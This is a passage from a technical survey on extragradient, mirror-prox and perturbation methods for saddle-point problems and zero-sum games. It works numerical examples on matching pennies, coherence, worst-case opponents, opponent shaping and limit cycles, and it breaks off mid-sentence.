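In a plain mirror-descent step, Player 1 has a loss of 0 from both actions, so p stays at 0.8. Player 2 gains 0.6 from heads and −0.6 from tails. The new weights are 0.5 × e^0.15 = 0.5809 for heads and 0.5 × e^−0.15 = 0.4304 for tails, so q becomes 0.5809/1.0113 = 0.5744. Player 2's divergence is now −½ ln(4 × 0.5744 × 0.4256) = 0.011.

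Mirror-prox uses the result, (0.8, 0.5744), as the look-ahead point. At this point, Player 1 loses 0.1489 from heads and −0.1489 from tails. Applying these losses to the original probabilities gives weights of 0.8 × e^−0.0372 = 0.7708 and 0.2 × e^0.0372 = 0.2076, so p becomes 0.7708/0.9784 = 0.7878. Player 2's gains depend only on p, which is still 0.8 at the look-ahead point, so q again becomes 0.5744.

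| | p | q | Player 1's KL divergence | Player 2's KL divergence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |
| Plain step | 0.8 | 0.5744 | 0.223 | 0.011 | 0.234 |
| Look-ahead step | 0.7878 | 0.5744 | 0.201 | 0.011 | 0.212 |

Both methods move Player 2 by the same amount, so the whole improvement comes from Player 1's earlier response, as in the Euclidean example.

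Multiplicative weights closely matches the Euclidean method near equilibrium. Let a be half the logarithm of Player 1's odds of heads, ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), and let b be the same quantity for Player 2. Plain multiplicative weights subtracts η(2q − 1) from a and adds η(2p − 1) to b. Near equilibrium, 2q − 1 is almost equal to b and 2p − 1 to a, so the updates are approximately gradient descent-ascent steps on the function ab. A look-ahead step in this region multiplies the total divergence by about 1 − η² + η⁴, a reduction of about 6 per cent at η = 0.25.

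### Coherent problems

Mirror-prox also converges on some problems that are not convex-concave. Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues (2018), in *Optimistic Mirror Descent in Saddle-Point Problems*, define a class of such problems through the inequality

F(z) · (z − z*) ≥ 0 for every allowed z.

This inequality means that a small step against the field never points away from z*. A problem is coherent if the points z* that satisfy the inequality are exactly the saddle points of f. It is strictly coherent if the left-hand side is also positive whenever z is not a saddle point. It is null-coherent if the left-hand side is zero for every z.

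Every convex-concave problem is coherent, and strictly convex-concave ones are strictly coherent. Matching pennies is null-coherent, as is every matrix game with an equilibrium that gives all actions positive probability. For xy, null coherence means that plain gradient steps make zero progress, as described earlier.

Coherence is weaker than monotonicity because it compares each point only with the solutions and not with every other point. The Euclidean convergence proof used monotonicity only to get F(w) · (w − z*) ≥ 0 at the look-ahead point, and coherence supplies this directly. Mertikopoulos and colleagues give the example

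f(x, y) = (x⁴y² + x² + 1)(x²y⁴ − y² + 1), with x and y between −1 and 1.

The only saddle point of f is (0, 0). When x = 1, Player 2's payoff has three peaks, with a value of 2 at y = 0 and 3 at y = ±1, so f is not concave in y. The problem is still strictly coherent, because F(z) · z is positive everywhere except at the origin.

Coherence is hard to verify for a problem as large as training a neural network. Even deciding whether any point satisfies the inequality is coNP-complete, so an efficient general test is unlikely to exist.

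### Why plain mirror descent drifts away

Expanding the definition of the divergence gives an identity for one plain mirror-descent step from z to z⁺:

D(z*, z⁺) = D(z*, z) + D(z, z⁺) − η F(z) · (z − z*).

In a null-coherent problem the last term is zero, so the divergence from the solution rises by D(z, z⁺), which is positive whenever the players move. In the matching pennies example, D(z, z⁺) is the increase of 0.011 in the table.

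Smaller steps don't fix this. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that plain mirror descent with exact gradients stays a positive divergence away from equilibrium, unless it starts there, in any two-player zero-sum matrix game whose equilibrium gives every action positive probability. Each step of size η raises the divergence by at most a constant times η². If the squared step sizes have a finite sum, the total rise is finite, and the players end up circling at a fixed divergence.

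The identity holds for entropy, but it can fail for the squared distance when a step leaves the allowed set. On xy with both variables between −1 and 1, a step of 0.5 from (1, 1) leads to (0.5, 1.5), and projection returns the point to (0.5, 1). The squared distance to the solution falls from 2 to 1.25. The claim by Mertikopoulos and colleagues that the divergence never falls in null-coherent problems is therefore too general for projected steps. Their conclusion about convergence still holds, because small steps near a saddle point inside the set don't reach the boundary, and the distance does rise there.

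In strictly coherent problems, the last term of the identity pulls the players towards the solution, and plain mirror descent converges without a look-ahead. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove this even for noisy gradients, if the step sizes sum to infinity but the sum of their squares is finite, as with steps of 1/n.

### What the look-ahead guarantees

For mirror-prox with exact gradients, the same paper proves convergence in all coherent problems, including null-coherent ones. The field must be Lipschitz, and the step sizes must stay below K/L and must not shrink to zero. The key inequality is

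D(z*, z⁺) ≤ D(z*, z) − ½(K − η²L²/K)|w − z|².

For the squared distance, this is Korpelevich's inequality divided by 2. In the matching pennies step, K and L are both 1, η is 0.25, and the trial step has length 0.1489, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in Player 2's two probabilities. The guaranteed drop is 0.0104, and the actual drop is 0.0107.

The convergence is monotonic, meaning the divergence from a solution never increases from one step to the next. It also holds for the last iterate, so it doesn't rely on averaging, which loses its guarantee outside the convex-concave class.

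Ma, Aeron and Mansour (2019), in *On the modes of convergence of Stochastic Optimistic Mirror Descent (OMD)*, corrected the result for the ICLR 2019 version of the paper. That version uses a weaker definition of coherence, in which one saddle point must satisfy the inequality everywhere but the others only nearby. Mirror-prox still converges under this definition, but Ma and colleagues could prove only that the divergence from the limit falls at every step after some initial number of steps.

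### Noisy gradients

The theorem for noisy gradients is weaker. One bad estimate can push the players away from the solution, so the divergence no longer falls at every step. Mertikopoulos and colleagues state that mirror-prox still converges with probability 1 if the problem is strictly coherent and the step sizes again have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. Plain mirror descent has the same guarantee under these conditions, so the theorem shows no advantage for the look-ahead. It also does not cover bilinear games such as matching pennies, where the look-ahead matters most.

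The game xy shows why the theorem doesn't extend directly to bilinear games. Each look-ahead step of size η multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 − η² + η⁴. If the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, the product of these factors doesn't converge to zero. With steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, the squared distance stays above 55 per cent of its starting value even with exact gradients.

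A constant step η doesn't solve the problem either. If each gradient estimate has independent noise with total variance σ², the noise adds about η²σ² to the expected squared distance at each step, while the contraction removes about η² times the current squared distance. The two balance when the squared distance is about σ², however small the step. Users therefore need more accurate gradients, a different pair of step sizes, or averaging. For averaged solutions of monotone problems, which include bilinear games, *Mirror-prox sliding methods for solving a class of monotone variational inequalities* (2021) cites a stochastic version of mirror-prox that reaches accuracy ε with on the order of 1/ε² samples.

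Ma and colleagues also found that the published proof did not fully justify convergence with probability 1 for either plain mirror descent or the look-ahead version. They proved the weaker result that, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, with probability at least 1 − δ the players eventually come within divergence ε of a solution and stay there. The sum of the squared step sizes must be below a limit that shrinks with both ε and δ, so greater accuracy or confidence requires smaller steps and a slower run.

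### Experiments with image generators

Mertikopoulos and colleagues tested the look-ahead on generative adversarial networks, which were the leading image generators in 2018 but have since largely given way to diffusion models. The first task was to reproduce a distribution of 16 clusters of points on a 4 × 4 grid. They trained the networks for at least 20,000 iterations with two standard optimisers, RMSprop and Adam, with and without the look-ahead's extra gradient step. The generator oscillated or produced only some of the clusters until they added the extra step, after which it learned the clusters more reliably and oscillated much less.

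The researchers then trained a generator with Adam on two image datasets, CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and CIFAR-10 (small images of animals and vehicles). On CIFAR-10, they averaged eight runs and measured image quality with two common metrics, the inception score and the Fréchet distance. After a warm-up period, the version with the extra step scored better on both and was more stable.

These experiments support adding the look-ahead to an optimiser in practice, but they don't test the theorems. Nobody had shown that the networks' training problems were coherent. Adam also rescales each parameter's step during training, and here it used separate running averages for the two gradient steps, so the method was not mirror-prox with one fixed divergence.

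### Two meanings of "optimistic mirror descent"

Mertikopoulos and colleagues use the name "optimistic mirror descent" for mirror-prox, which evaluates two gradients per iteration. Other papers use it for a method that evaluates only one. Both uses go back to *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2013), which studies a player who must choose a strategy before seeing that round's gradient. The player takes a prox step from a base point along a predicted gradient, plays the resulting strategy, and observes the true gradient there. The player then takes a second prox step from the same base point, this time along the true gradient, to get the next base point.

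The number of gradient evaluations depends on where the prediction comes from. Mirror-prox computes a fresh gradient at the base point, whereas a method that reuses the previous round's gradient needs only one new gradient per iteration. Rakhlin and Sridharan reuse gradients this way for repeated matrix games in which each player sees only the payoffs against the strategy the opponent played.

*Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) also calls its training method optimistic mirror descent, but Jiang and Mokhtari (2022), in *Generalized Optimistic Methods for Convex-Concave Saddle Point Problems*, place that method in the one-gradient family. The convergence theorem for coherent problems above covers the two-gradient method, so it doesn't automatically apply to this one. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2020) later proved convergence for another one-gradient method, optimistic dual extrapolation, under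 several coherence-type assumptions.

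## In what sense does looking ahead choose a worst-case opponent?

At the look-ahead point of extragradient or mirror-prox, Player 1 faces an opponent who has taken a step towards exploiting Player 1's current strategy. To first order, this opponent is the hardest one in a small neighbourhood of the current opponent.

### The hardest opponent nearby

Let g be the gradient of f in y at the current point (x, y). The trial step moves Player 2 to v = P(y + ηg). This v is also the allowed strategy y′ that maximises

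f(x, y) + g · (y′ − y) − |y′ − y|²/(2η).

The first two terms are the linearised payoff, which replaces f(x, ·) with its tangent at y. The last term penalises Player 2 for moving away from y. Maximising the expression is the Euclidean prox step of mirror descent, with ascent in place of descent, so its solution is the projection v.

Replacing the penalty with a hard limit on distance, set at v's distance from y, still gives v. Any allowed opponent within that limit with a higher linearised payoff would also beat v in the penalised problem. Without constraints, v lies at distance η|g| from y, so the neighbourhood is wide when Player 2 can improve quickly and shrinks to a point at the saddle point. In mirror-prox, the Bregman divergence replaces the squared distance, which changes the neighbourhood's shape.

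The tangent approximation puts Player 2's gain from the trial step at g · ηg = η|g|². Raghunathan, Cherian and Jha (2019), in *Game Theoretic Optimization via Gradient-based Nikaido-Isoda Function*, prove that the true gain is between 0.5 and 1.5 times this amount when η is at most 1/L. If f is concave in y, the payoff never rises above its tangent, so no opponent within distance η|g| of y can gain more than η|g|². In a convex-concave game without constraints, the trial step therefore gains at least half as much as the hardest opponent in that neighbourhood, and at least three quarters as much when η = 1/(2L). In a matrix game the tangent is exact, so the trial step chooses the hardest opponent in the neighbourhood exactly.

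Raghunathan and colleagues add up both players' gains from their trial steps to get a local version of the duality gap. For xy on an unbounded set, this local gap equals η(x² + y²), so it stays finite, unlike the ordinary gap. They prove that the local gap is zero exactly where each player's gradient in its own strategy is zero. In a convex-concave game, those points are the Nash equilibria.

### The perturbation method

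Kallio and Ruszczynski (1994), in *Perturbation Methods for Saddle Point Computation*, turned the idea of training against a harder opponent into a family of algorithms. Each iteration has four parts:

1. Choose a perturbed opponent v for Player 1 and a perturbed opponent u for Player 2.
2. Compute the gap E = f(x, v) − f(u, y), and stop if it is zero.
3. Compute the gradient of f in x at (x, v) and the gradient of f in y at (u, y).
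4. Move x downhill and y uphill along these gradients with step size τ = γE/|d|², and project onto the allowed sets.

Here |d|² is the sum of the two squared gradient lengths, and γ is a relaxation parameter that the user fixes between 0 and 2.

Take f = xy at (1, 0), and let each perturbation be a gradient step of size 0.5. Player 2's perturbed strategy is v = 0.5. Player 1's stays at u = 1 because Player 2's fair toss (y = 0) makes the gradient in x zero. The gap is 1 × 0.5 − 1 × 0 = 0.5. The gradient in x at (1, 0.5) is 0.5 and the gradient in y at (1, 0) is 1, so |d|² is 1.25. With γ = 1, the step size is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, and the new point is (0.8, 0.4). The squared distance to the saddle point falls from 1 to 0.8.

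The proximal point method reaches this same point from (1, 0) with step size 0.5. On xy, the two methods agree at every point when γ = 1, so here the step-size rule gives the same result as solving the proximal equation. Extragradient uses the same two gradients but keeps the step size at 0.5, which corresponds to γ = 1.25, and ends slightly further from the saddle point. For a perturbation of size α on xy, extragradient corresponds to γ = 1 + α². This stays below 2 only if α is below 1, which is Korpelevich's limit on the step size.

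The convergence proof is short. Let (x*, y*) be a saddle point and W the squared distance to it. Since f is convex in x,

|x⁺ − x*|² ≤ |x − x*|² − 2τ[f(x, v) − f(x*, v)] + τ²|d_x|²,

where x⁺ is the new x and d_x is Player 1's gradient. Player 2 has a matching inequality, because f is concave in y. Their sum contains the gap E and a leftover term, f(u, y*) − f(x*, v). The leftover is never negative, because the definition of a saddle point gives f(x*, v) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(u, y*). Dropping it leaves

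W⁺ ≤ W − 2τE + τ²|d|².

The right-hand side is smallest at τ = E/|d|², which is the rule with γ = 1. For general γ, the squared distance falls by at least γ(2 − γ)E²/|d|². These reductions have a finite sum, so the gap shrinks to zero if the gradients stay bounded.

This argument works for any method of finding u and v that meets Kallio and Ruszczynski's two conditions. The perturbed opponents must stay bounded when the players do, and the gap may approach zero only at a saddle point. Any rule that finds some improvement whenever one exists works, even if the opponent it finds is far from the strongest.

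### Three ways to find the opponent

Kallio and Ruszczynski give three rules that meet these conditions.

A gradient step of size α below 1/L is the option that needs the least computation. The source omits the short check of the second condition. The projection property gives g · (v − y) ≥ |v − y|²/α, and the Lipschitz condition limits how far f can fall below its tangent, so Player 2 gains at least (1/α − L/2)|v − y|². Player 1's gain has the same form. A gap of zero therefore means that neither player moved in the trial step, which happens only at a saddle point.

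A full best response uses the strongest opponent in the whole strategy set, which must be bounded. The gap E is then the ordinary duality gap, and the algorithm becomes a subgradient method (gradient descent for functions with kinks) that minimises this gap.

A penalised best response maximises f(x, y′) − ρ|y′ − y|²/2 over y′, using the true payoff instead of its tangent. It does not require bounded sets or a smooth f. Ruszczynski (1994), in *A Partial Regularization Method for Saddle Point Seeking*, compares it with extragradient and notes that using the true payoff lets the method handle nonsmooth problems.

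Ruszczynski's analysis also shows that Player 1 takes an ordinary gradient descent step on a penalised worst-case loss, defined as the largest value of f(x, y′) − ρ|y′ − y|²/2 over all y′. The gradient of this loss in x equals the gradient of f in x at (x, v), where v is the penalised best response. For f = xy with ρ = 1/α, the loss is xy + αx²/2. The original payoff is linear in x, but the added term makes the loss curve upward, with its minimum at x = −y/α. Player 2's counterpart is xy − αy²/2. The added curvature pulls the players toward the origin, which plain gradient steps on xy don't do.

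We can compare the three rules on matching pennies, starting from (0.8, 0.4), where the example above ended. The squared distance there is 0.8, and γ is 1 throughout.

| Perturbation | Player 1's opponent v | Player 2's opponent u | Gap | New point | New squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step, α = 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | (0.48, 0.64) | 0.64 |
| Penalised best response, ρ = 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | (0.48, 0.64) | 0.64 |
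| Full best response | 1 | −1 | 1.2 | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.08 |

The first two rows are identical because the payoff is linear in each strategy. The full best response does much better, and its next step lands exactly on the saddle point. If a best response is easy to compute, there is no reason in this game to prefer a nearby opponent.

The drawback of full best responses is that they can change abruptly. In the table, Player 2 faces an opponent who always shows tails, but after the step y has changed sign and the opponent always shows heads. A tiny change around y = 0 can cause this switch, while the opponent from a gradient step, x − αy, moves by only α times the change in y.

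The gap-based step size handles the jumps because it shrinks with the gap. A fixed step size can make the players cycle. For example, with steps of 0.3 from (0.8, 0.4), full best responses move the players to (0.5, 0.1), (0.2, −0.2) and (−0.1, 0.1), then back to (0.2, −0.2), and they alternate between the last two points forever.

*Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues, 2019) applies the full-best-response rule to games with hidden information. At each iteration, the algorithm computes a best response to each player's policy, then improves each policy by a gradient step against that best response. One theorem shows that, for policies stored as tables, if the step size shrinks like 1/√t, where t is the iteration number, some policy along the way is close to equilibrium. In tests on four benchmark games,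 the algorithm converged about as fast as fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimisation, a regret-based method widely used in computer poker, and it did not need to average policies.

Martin and Sandholm (2023) point out in *ApproxED* that computing a best response at every iteration is often impractical. They add that jumps in the best response are a problem when the opponent is itself a learner, because an opponent that has learned to exploit one strategy must relearn its response every time the other player's strategy changes sign. To address this, they train a network that takes the current strategies as input and outputs approximate best responses, so that old responses remain available when play returns to a familiar region.

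It also matters that the perturbation method uses the harder opponents only to find a direction, and the players don't move to the perturbed points themselves. On xy, the penalised best responses to (x, y) are x − αy and y + αx, so if both players moved to them, they would be running gradient descent-ascent and would spiral outward. *Best-response schemes*, in which all players switch to their best responses at once, need a stronger property. *On the Sampling-based Computation of Nash Equilibria under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that their convergence relies on the penalised best-response map being contractive, meaning that it brings any two points closer together.

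### Choosing from a candidate set

Zhong and colleagues brought the perturbation method to reinforcement learning. They train n pairs of policies at once and choose each policy's opponent by its results. For a policy x, the opponent is

v = the y in the candidate set with the highest estimated payoff f̂(x, y),

and for a policy y, it is the x in the candidate set with the lowest f̂(x, y). The estimate f̂ is the average total reward over m trajectories. In their main algorithm the candidate set is the current population. Since this set includes the policy's own partner, the chosen opponent is never weaker than the partner, apart from estimation error.

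They remark that extragradient is a local approximation to this rule, with a neighbourhood as the candidate set. The derivation above supports this, except that extragradient uses a single gradient to predict which candidate would be hardest instead of comparing them by playing against them. They preferred a population partly because they considered the trajectories used for a trial step wasted.

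For exact payoffs and gradients, Zhong and colleagues adopt Kallio and Ruszczynski's theorem and its condition on the gap. They note that the whole strategy set meets this condition, and that neighbourhoods of the current strategies can too. A population may meet it only approximately, if it is large and diverse enough. Their version of the theorem is incomplete because it only requires the step size to stay below E/|d|², so steps could shrink so quickly that the players stop short of the saddle point. Kallio and Ruszczynski avoid this by fixing γ.

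A neighbourhood of y is enough because the payoff is concave in the opponent's strategy. Suppose an opponent y′, at distance D from y, would gain G against x. An opponent who moves a fraction t of the way from y to y′ gains at least tG, because a concave function never lies below the straight line between two of its points. A neighbourhood of radius r therefore contains an opponent who gains at least Gr/D, so if no nearby opponent can exploit Player 1, no distant one can either. This argument fails for payoffs that aren't concave, where a distant opponent may be able to exploit Player 1 even when no nearby one can.

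In matching pennies at (0.5, 0), for example, the full best response gains 0.5. The best opponent within a distance of 0.1 gains 0.05, exactly the tenth that the argument implies.

This factor of r/D makes no difference to convergence with exact gradients, but it matters when the players estimate payoffs from games. Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − O(δ), the sampled algorithm reaches an approximate equilibrium with error of order ε if iteration k uses at least

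m_k = (2R²B²D²/ε²) log(2d · 2^k/δ)

trajectories. Here R bounds the total reward, B bounds the gradient of the log-probability of an action, D is the diameter of the strategy sets and d is the number of parameters. The number of trajectories per iteration grows with k without limit, because each iteration must be more reliable than the last to keep the total failure probability small. If the parameters are the action probabilities themselves, B is infinite unless the algorithm keeps every probability above some floor.

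The sampled theorem also requires that if no opponent in the candidate set gains more than ε, then no opponent anywhere gains more than ε. A small neighbourhood fails this requirement even in matching pennies. With ε = 0.1, the point (0.5, 0) passes the test against opponents within a distance of 0.1, although the full best response gains 0.5. To guarantee a global error of ε, the algorithm would have to reduce the local gap to about εr/D. By the formula above, a neighbourhood one tenth as wide as the strategy set would then need about a hundred times as many trajectories per iteration.

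Other candidate sets have different problems. Martin and Sandholm tried training a small ensemble of responses to the current strategy and always using the strongest one. In some games the same response was always the strongest, so the others were never trained and the method reduced to plain gradient steps. They solved this by training every response, with more weight on the stronger ones.

### Moving one player or both

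The perturbation method trains the current x against the perturbed v, and the current y against the perturbed u. Extragradient instead moves both players before computing either gradient, so Player 1's gradient is taken at (u, v) and describes how a future Player 1 should change when facing a future Player 2. The trial step also moves Player 2 to v in order to exploit x, so v need not be the hardest nearby opponent for u.

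The two methods read the same gradients when f is bilinear, because the gradient in x then depends only on y and the gradient in y only on x. They differ when a player's gradient also depends on its own strategy. Take

f(x, y) = x²/2 + xy − y²/2

at (1, 0), with a step size of 0.5 throughout. Both trial steps lead to 0.5, so u = v = 0.5.

| Method | Gradient in x | Gradient in y | New point | Squared distance from (0, 0) |
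|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent-ascent | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Extragradient | 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 |
| Opponent moves only | 1.5 | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.125 |

One step on one function shows that the directions can differ a good deal, though it doesn't rank the methods. To first order, they differ because extragradient includes how each player's gradient changes with its own strategy, which the opponent-only version leaves out. If the players don't interact, the opponent-only version is ordinary gradient descent. On x²/2 alone, it multiplies x by 1 − η at each step, while extragradient multiplies it by 1 − η + η² and so shrinks x more slowly. This fits Korpelevich's finding that the extra gradient has no advantage for plain minimisation.

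Moving only the opponent doesn't require the gap-based step size either. Without constraints, the gap is at least (α − Lα²/2)|F|², and |d| is at most (1 + αL)|F|. Substituting these bounds into the perturbation inequality with τ = α shows that the distance to a saddle point falls whenever 2 − αL > (1 + αL)², which holds for α up to about 0.3/L. Moving both players has a better guarantee for a fixed step, because Korpelevich's proof allows steps up to 1/L.

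In self-play with neural networks, a policy's gradient always depends on its own parameters, so extragradient and the opponent-only version require different games. Extragradient estimates its second set of gradients from games between the two look-ahead policies. The opponent-only version needs two sets of games, one for each current policy against the other player's look-ahead policy. Only the opponent-only version literally trains against the hardest nearby opponent; that description of extragradient is exact in matrix games and approximate elsewhere.

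### Anticipating an opponent and shaping one

Researchers in multi-agent learning arrived at the opponent-only update for a different reason: they wanted each player to respond to the opponent's predicted play instead of its past play. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) traces the idea to 1993 work by Conlisk, in which each player extends the opponent's most recent change in a straight line and responds to the forecast.

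In *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction* (Zhang and Lesser, 2010), each player instead assumes that the opponent will take a gradient step of length α to improve the opponent's payoff, and computes its own gradient against the result. In a zero-sum game this matches the perturbation method's choice of opponent, because the step that most improves the opponent's payoff also most reduces the player's. In other games the predicted step may help the player, so the forecast opponent is not necessarily a worst case.

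Zhang and Lesser prove that this update converges to a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game with two actions each, for infinitesimal steps and a sufficiently small α. It still converges if only one player anticipates and the other uses plain gradient steps. On xy, the distance to the saddle point shrinks like e^(−αt) if both players anticipate, and like e^(−αt/2) if only one does and α is below 2. When the players' interests are aligned, long forecasts can reverse the sign of a player's gradient and lead to a point that is not an equilibrium.

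The theorem assumes that each player knows the other's strategy and gradient. Zhang and Lesser designed a practical algorithm for settings where players see only their own rewards. In a simulated network of 100 agents that passed tasks to one another, it reduced the average service time to 24.9 time units, compared with 30.3 and 34.3 for two earlier algorithms. Its lead was smaller in a packet-routing task, at 9.9 against 10.2 and 11.6. The algorithm replaces the forecast with a term computed from the player's own action values and probabilities. The results therefore support the idea that the damping produced by anticipation helps, but they don't test whether forecasting the opponent works.

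The forecasts are also inconsistent with each other. *Meta-Value Learning* (2023) observes that each player treats itself as standing still and the opponent as a plain gradient learner, although the opponent may also be looking ahead. On xy, with step size and forecast length both equal to α, Player 1 expects Player 2 to move to y + αx, but Player 2 moves to y + αx − α²y, so the forecast is off by only α²y. The proximal point method avoids this error because each player responds to the strategy the other adopts.

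Jelassi, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues (2020), in *Extragradient with player sampling for faster Nash equilibrium finding*, describe extragradient's trial step as "opponent shaping", since each player anticipates the others' next moves. Other researchers use the term more narrowly, for a player who tries to influence the opponent's next move. Let v(x) = y + α × (gradient of f in y at (x, y)) be the opponent's predicted next move. An anticipating player computes v once, treats it as fixed, and differentiates f(x, v) with respect to x. A shaping player also differentiates through v, which depends on x, to include the effect of its own change on the opponent's learning step.

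*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) compares LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which shapes the opponent's learning, with a method it calls LookAhead, which anticipates that learning. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. LOLA players learn tit-for-tat, which rewards cooperation and punishes defection, while LookAhead players mostly defect.

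Shaping can also drive players away from a good solution. Letcher and colleagues illustrate this with a tandem bicycle whose riders face opposite ways and apply forces x and y. Their losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y, and the stable solutions are the points where x + y = 1. Each LOLA player pushes harder, predicting that the other will push less in response. With a step size of 0.1, they settle at x + y = 4/3, where each player's loss is 0.44 higher than at x + y = 1 with the same x − y. LookAhead stays at the stable solutions, and Letcher and colleagues prove that it converges to stable solutions when it starts nearby in all differentiable games, under mild conditions and with small enough steps. Their own algorithm adjusts the amount of shaping at each step to keep this guarantee.

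This failure cannot occur in a two-player zero-sum game. The shaping term is proportional to the effect of the opponent's strategy on the player's loss, and in a zero-sum game that effect is zero wherever the opponent's gradient is zero. Shaping therefore does not move any saddle point where no constraints are active. On xy, anticipating the opponent adds αx to Player 1's gradient, and shaping adds another αx.

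## When does the nearby worst opponent differ from the true one?

A payoff that isn't concave in the opponent's strategy can have several peaks. The look-ahead step moves toward the nearest one, but a much stronger opponent may be at another.

### A payoff with two peaks

Fix Player 1's strategy and suppose that Player 2's payoff is

g(y) = −(y² − 1)² + 0.5y.

Its slope is −4y³ + 4y + 0.5, which is zero at about −0.930, −0.127 and 1.057.

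| y | Payoff | |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.500 | current opponent |
| −0.975 | −0.490 | after a look-ahead step of size 0.05 |
| −0.930 | −0.483 | nearby peak |
| −0.127 | −1.032 | valley |
| 1.057 | 0.515 | true worst case for Player 1 |

The look-ahead step gains 0.01 and repeating it gains at most 0.017, while a best response gains 1.015. If the payoff were concave, some opponent within 0.5 of the current one would gain at least 0.24. Here, the strongest opponent in a neighbourhood of −1 is on the higher hill only if the radius is at least about 1.41. A single gradient step from −1 would cross the valley only with a step size above 1.75, far larger than the convergence proofs allow.

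The wrong opponent can also reverse the direction of Player 1's training. Let the full payoff be

f(x, y) = −(y² − 1)² + 0.5y + xy,

which equals g(y) at x = 0. The gradient in x is y. Against the look-ahead opponent at −0.975, Player 1 therefore raises x to 0.049, and the most that a best response could win rises from 0.515 to 0.566. A step of the same size against the true best response lowers x to −0.053 and reduces that figure to 0.459. Player 1's safest strategy is x = −0.5, where no opponent can win more than 0.

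### Policies with many parameters or several moves

Neural networks make payoffs non-concave even in matching pennies. Suppose Player 2's network has two layers with one weight each, so that y = w₁w₂, and Player 1 plays x = 0.5. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give y = 1 and a payoff of 0.5. Their midpoint, (0, 0), gives a payoff of 0, but a concave payoff would be at least 0.5 there. The gradient at (0, 0) is also zero, so the look-ahead opponent doesn't move, although a best response would win 0.5. Larger networks have many such pairs of different weights that give the same behaviour. *Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization* (2025) notes that the games in modern machine learning are rarely monotone.

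In games with several moves, a player's expected payoff need not be concave in its action probabilities, even when a table stores each probability separately. Suppose Player 1's strategy is fixed, and Player 2 earns 1 if it chooses correctly in two successive states and 0 otherwise. If its probabilities of choosing correctly are p and q, its expected payoff is pq. From p = q = 0.1, a gradient step of size 0.1 raises both probabilities to 0.11 and the payoff to about 0.012. After 25 such steps, Player 2 reaches its best response, with payoff 1. Repeated steps find the true worst opponent in this game, but a single look-ahead step barely moves Player 2 towards it.

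Repeated gradient steps can still fail to find the best response if Player 2 rarely reaches some states. At p = q = 0, the gradient is zero, so Player 2 stays there. If half the episodes start in the second state, the payoff becomes (pq + q)/2. Raising q then always increases the payoff, and once q is positive, raising p does too. Gradient steps therefore reach the best response from any start.

*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) proves a general result of this kind for two-player zero-sum Markov games, in which the players' actions determine how the game moves between states. The proof uses gradient domination, which means that a policy's shortfall from a best response is at most a constant times the improvement its gradient predicts. So a policy whose gradient predicts no improvement is a best response, even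 if the payoff isn't concave.

The theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues covers tabular policies that explore at random with a small probability. It assumes that episodes start often enough in every state that matters under best-response play, and that every state has some chance of ending the game. One player learns much more slowly than the other, with a learning rate of order ε^10.5 rather than ε^6 for a target error ε. At ε = 0.1, the rates differ by a factor of about 30,000, ignoring constants, so the faster player can come close to a best response before the slower player changes much. After a number of episodes polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the game, the slower player's policies are, on average over the run, within ε of the best worst-case result. Daskalakis and colleagues expect that extending the proof to extragradient updates would need new techniques.

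*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) reports that known methods converge to a min-max point when gradient domination holds for both players. If it holds for only one, they converge to a stationary point, where both gradients vanish but a player may still have a better strategy elsewhere.

### Cycles and false solutions

If we continue training on the two-peak game with small steps, Player 1 keeps raising x while the opponent stays on the left-hand hill. That hill disappears when x reaches about 1.04, by which time a best response could win 1.67. The opponent then moves to the right-hand hill, x falls, and the process repeats in the other direction. In the limit of small steps, y follows the equation

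y″ = (4 − 12y²)y′ − y.

This is a van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of self-sustaining oscillation. Every path except the stationary one converges to the same cycle.

Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, study the family of games

f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4),

which includes the two-peak game when ε = 4, after shifting x by 0.5 and dropping a constant. For small ε, the players are drawn to a cycle near the circle x² + y² = 4/3, which contains no stationary point. Extragradient doesn't escape this cycle if its step sizes shrink towards zero. The look-ahead changes the gradient by an amount proportional to the step size, so its effect fades as the steps shrink. On xy alone this small correction decides the outcome, because the field neither attracts nor repels. Here the field itself pulls the players towards the cycle.

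Larger steps can stop the cycling without leading to a solution. Near (0, 0), an extragradient step of size η multiplies the squared distance from that point by about 1 + ηε − η² on average. With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the factor is 0.991, so the method converges to (0, 0) when it starts nearby. But (0, 0) is not a solution, because y = 0 is the lowest point between Player 2's two peaks, and Player 2 would gain by moving in either direction.

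Cycles can also trap the players when a true solution exists. Pethick, Latafat and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping limit cycles*, construct the game

f(x, y) = xy + ψ(x) − ψ(y), with ψ(z) = z²/3 − z⁴/3 + 2z⁶/21.

Since ψ is positive everywhere except at 0, the point (0, 0) is a Nash equilibrium over the whole strategy set. A repelling cycle surrounds this point, and an attracting cycle surrounds the repelling one. In a test with noisy gradients, extragradient with shrinking steps stayed on the attracting cycle. It escaped when the look-ahead step stayed at 1/L and only the second step shrank.

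A better-known test game, "Forsaken", is less suitable for this purpose. Hsieh and colleagues define it as

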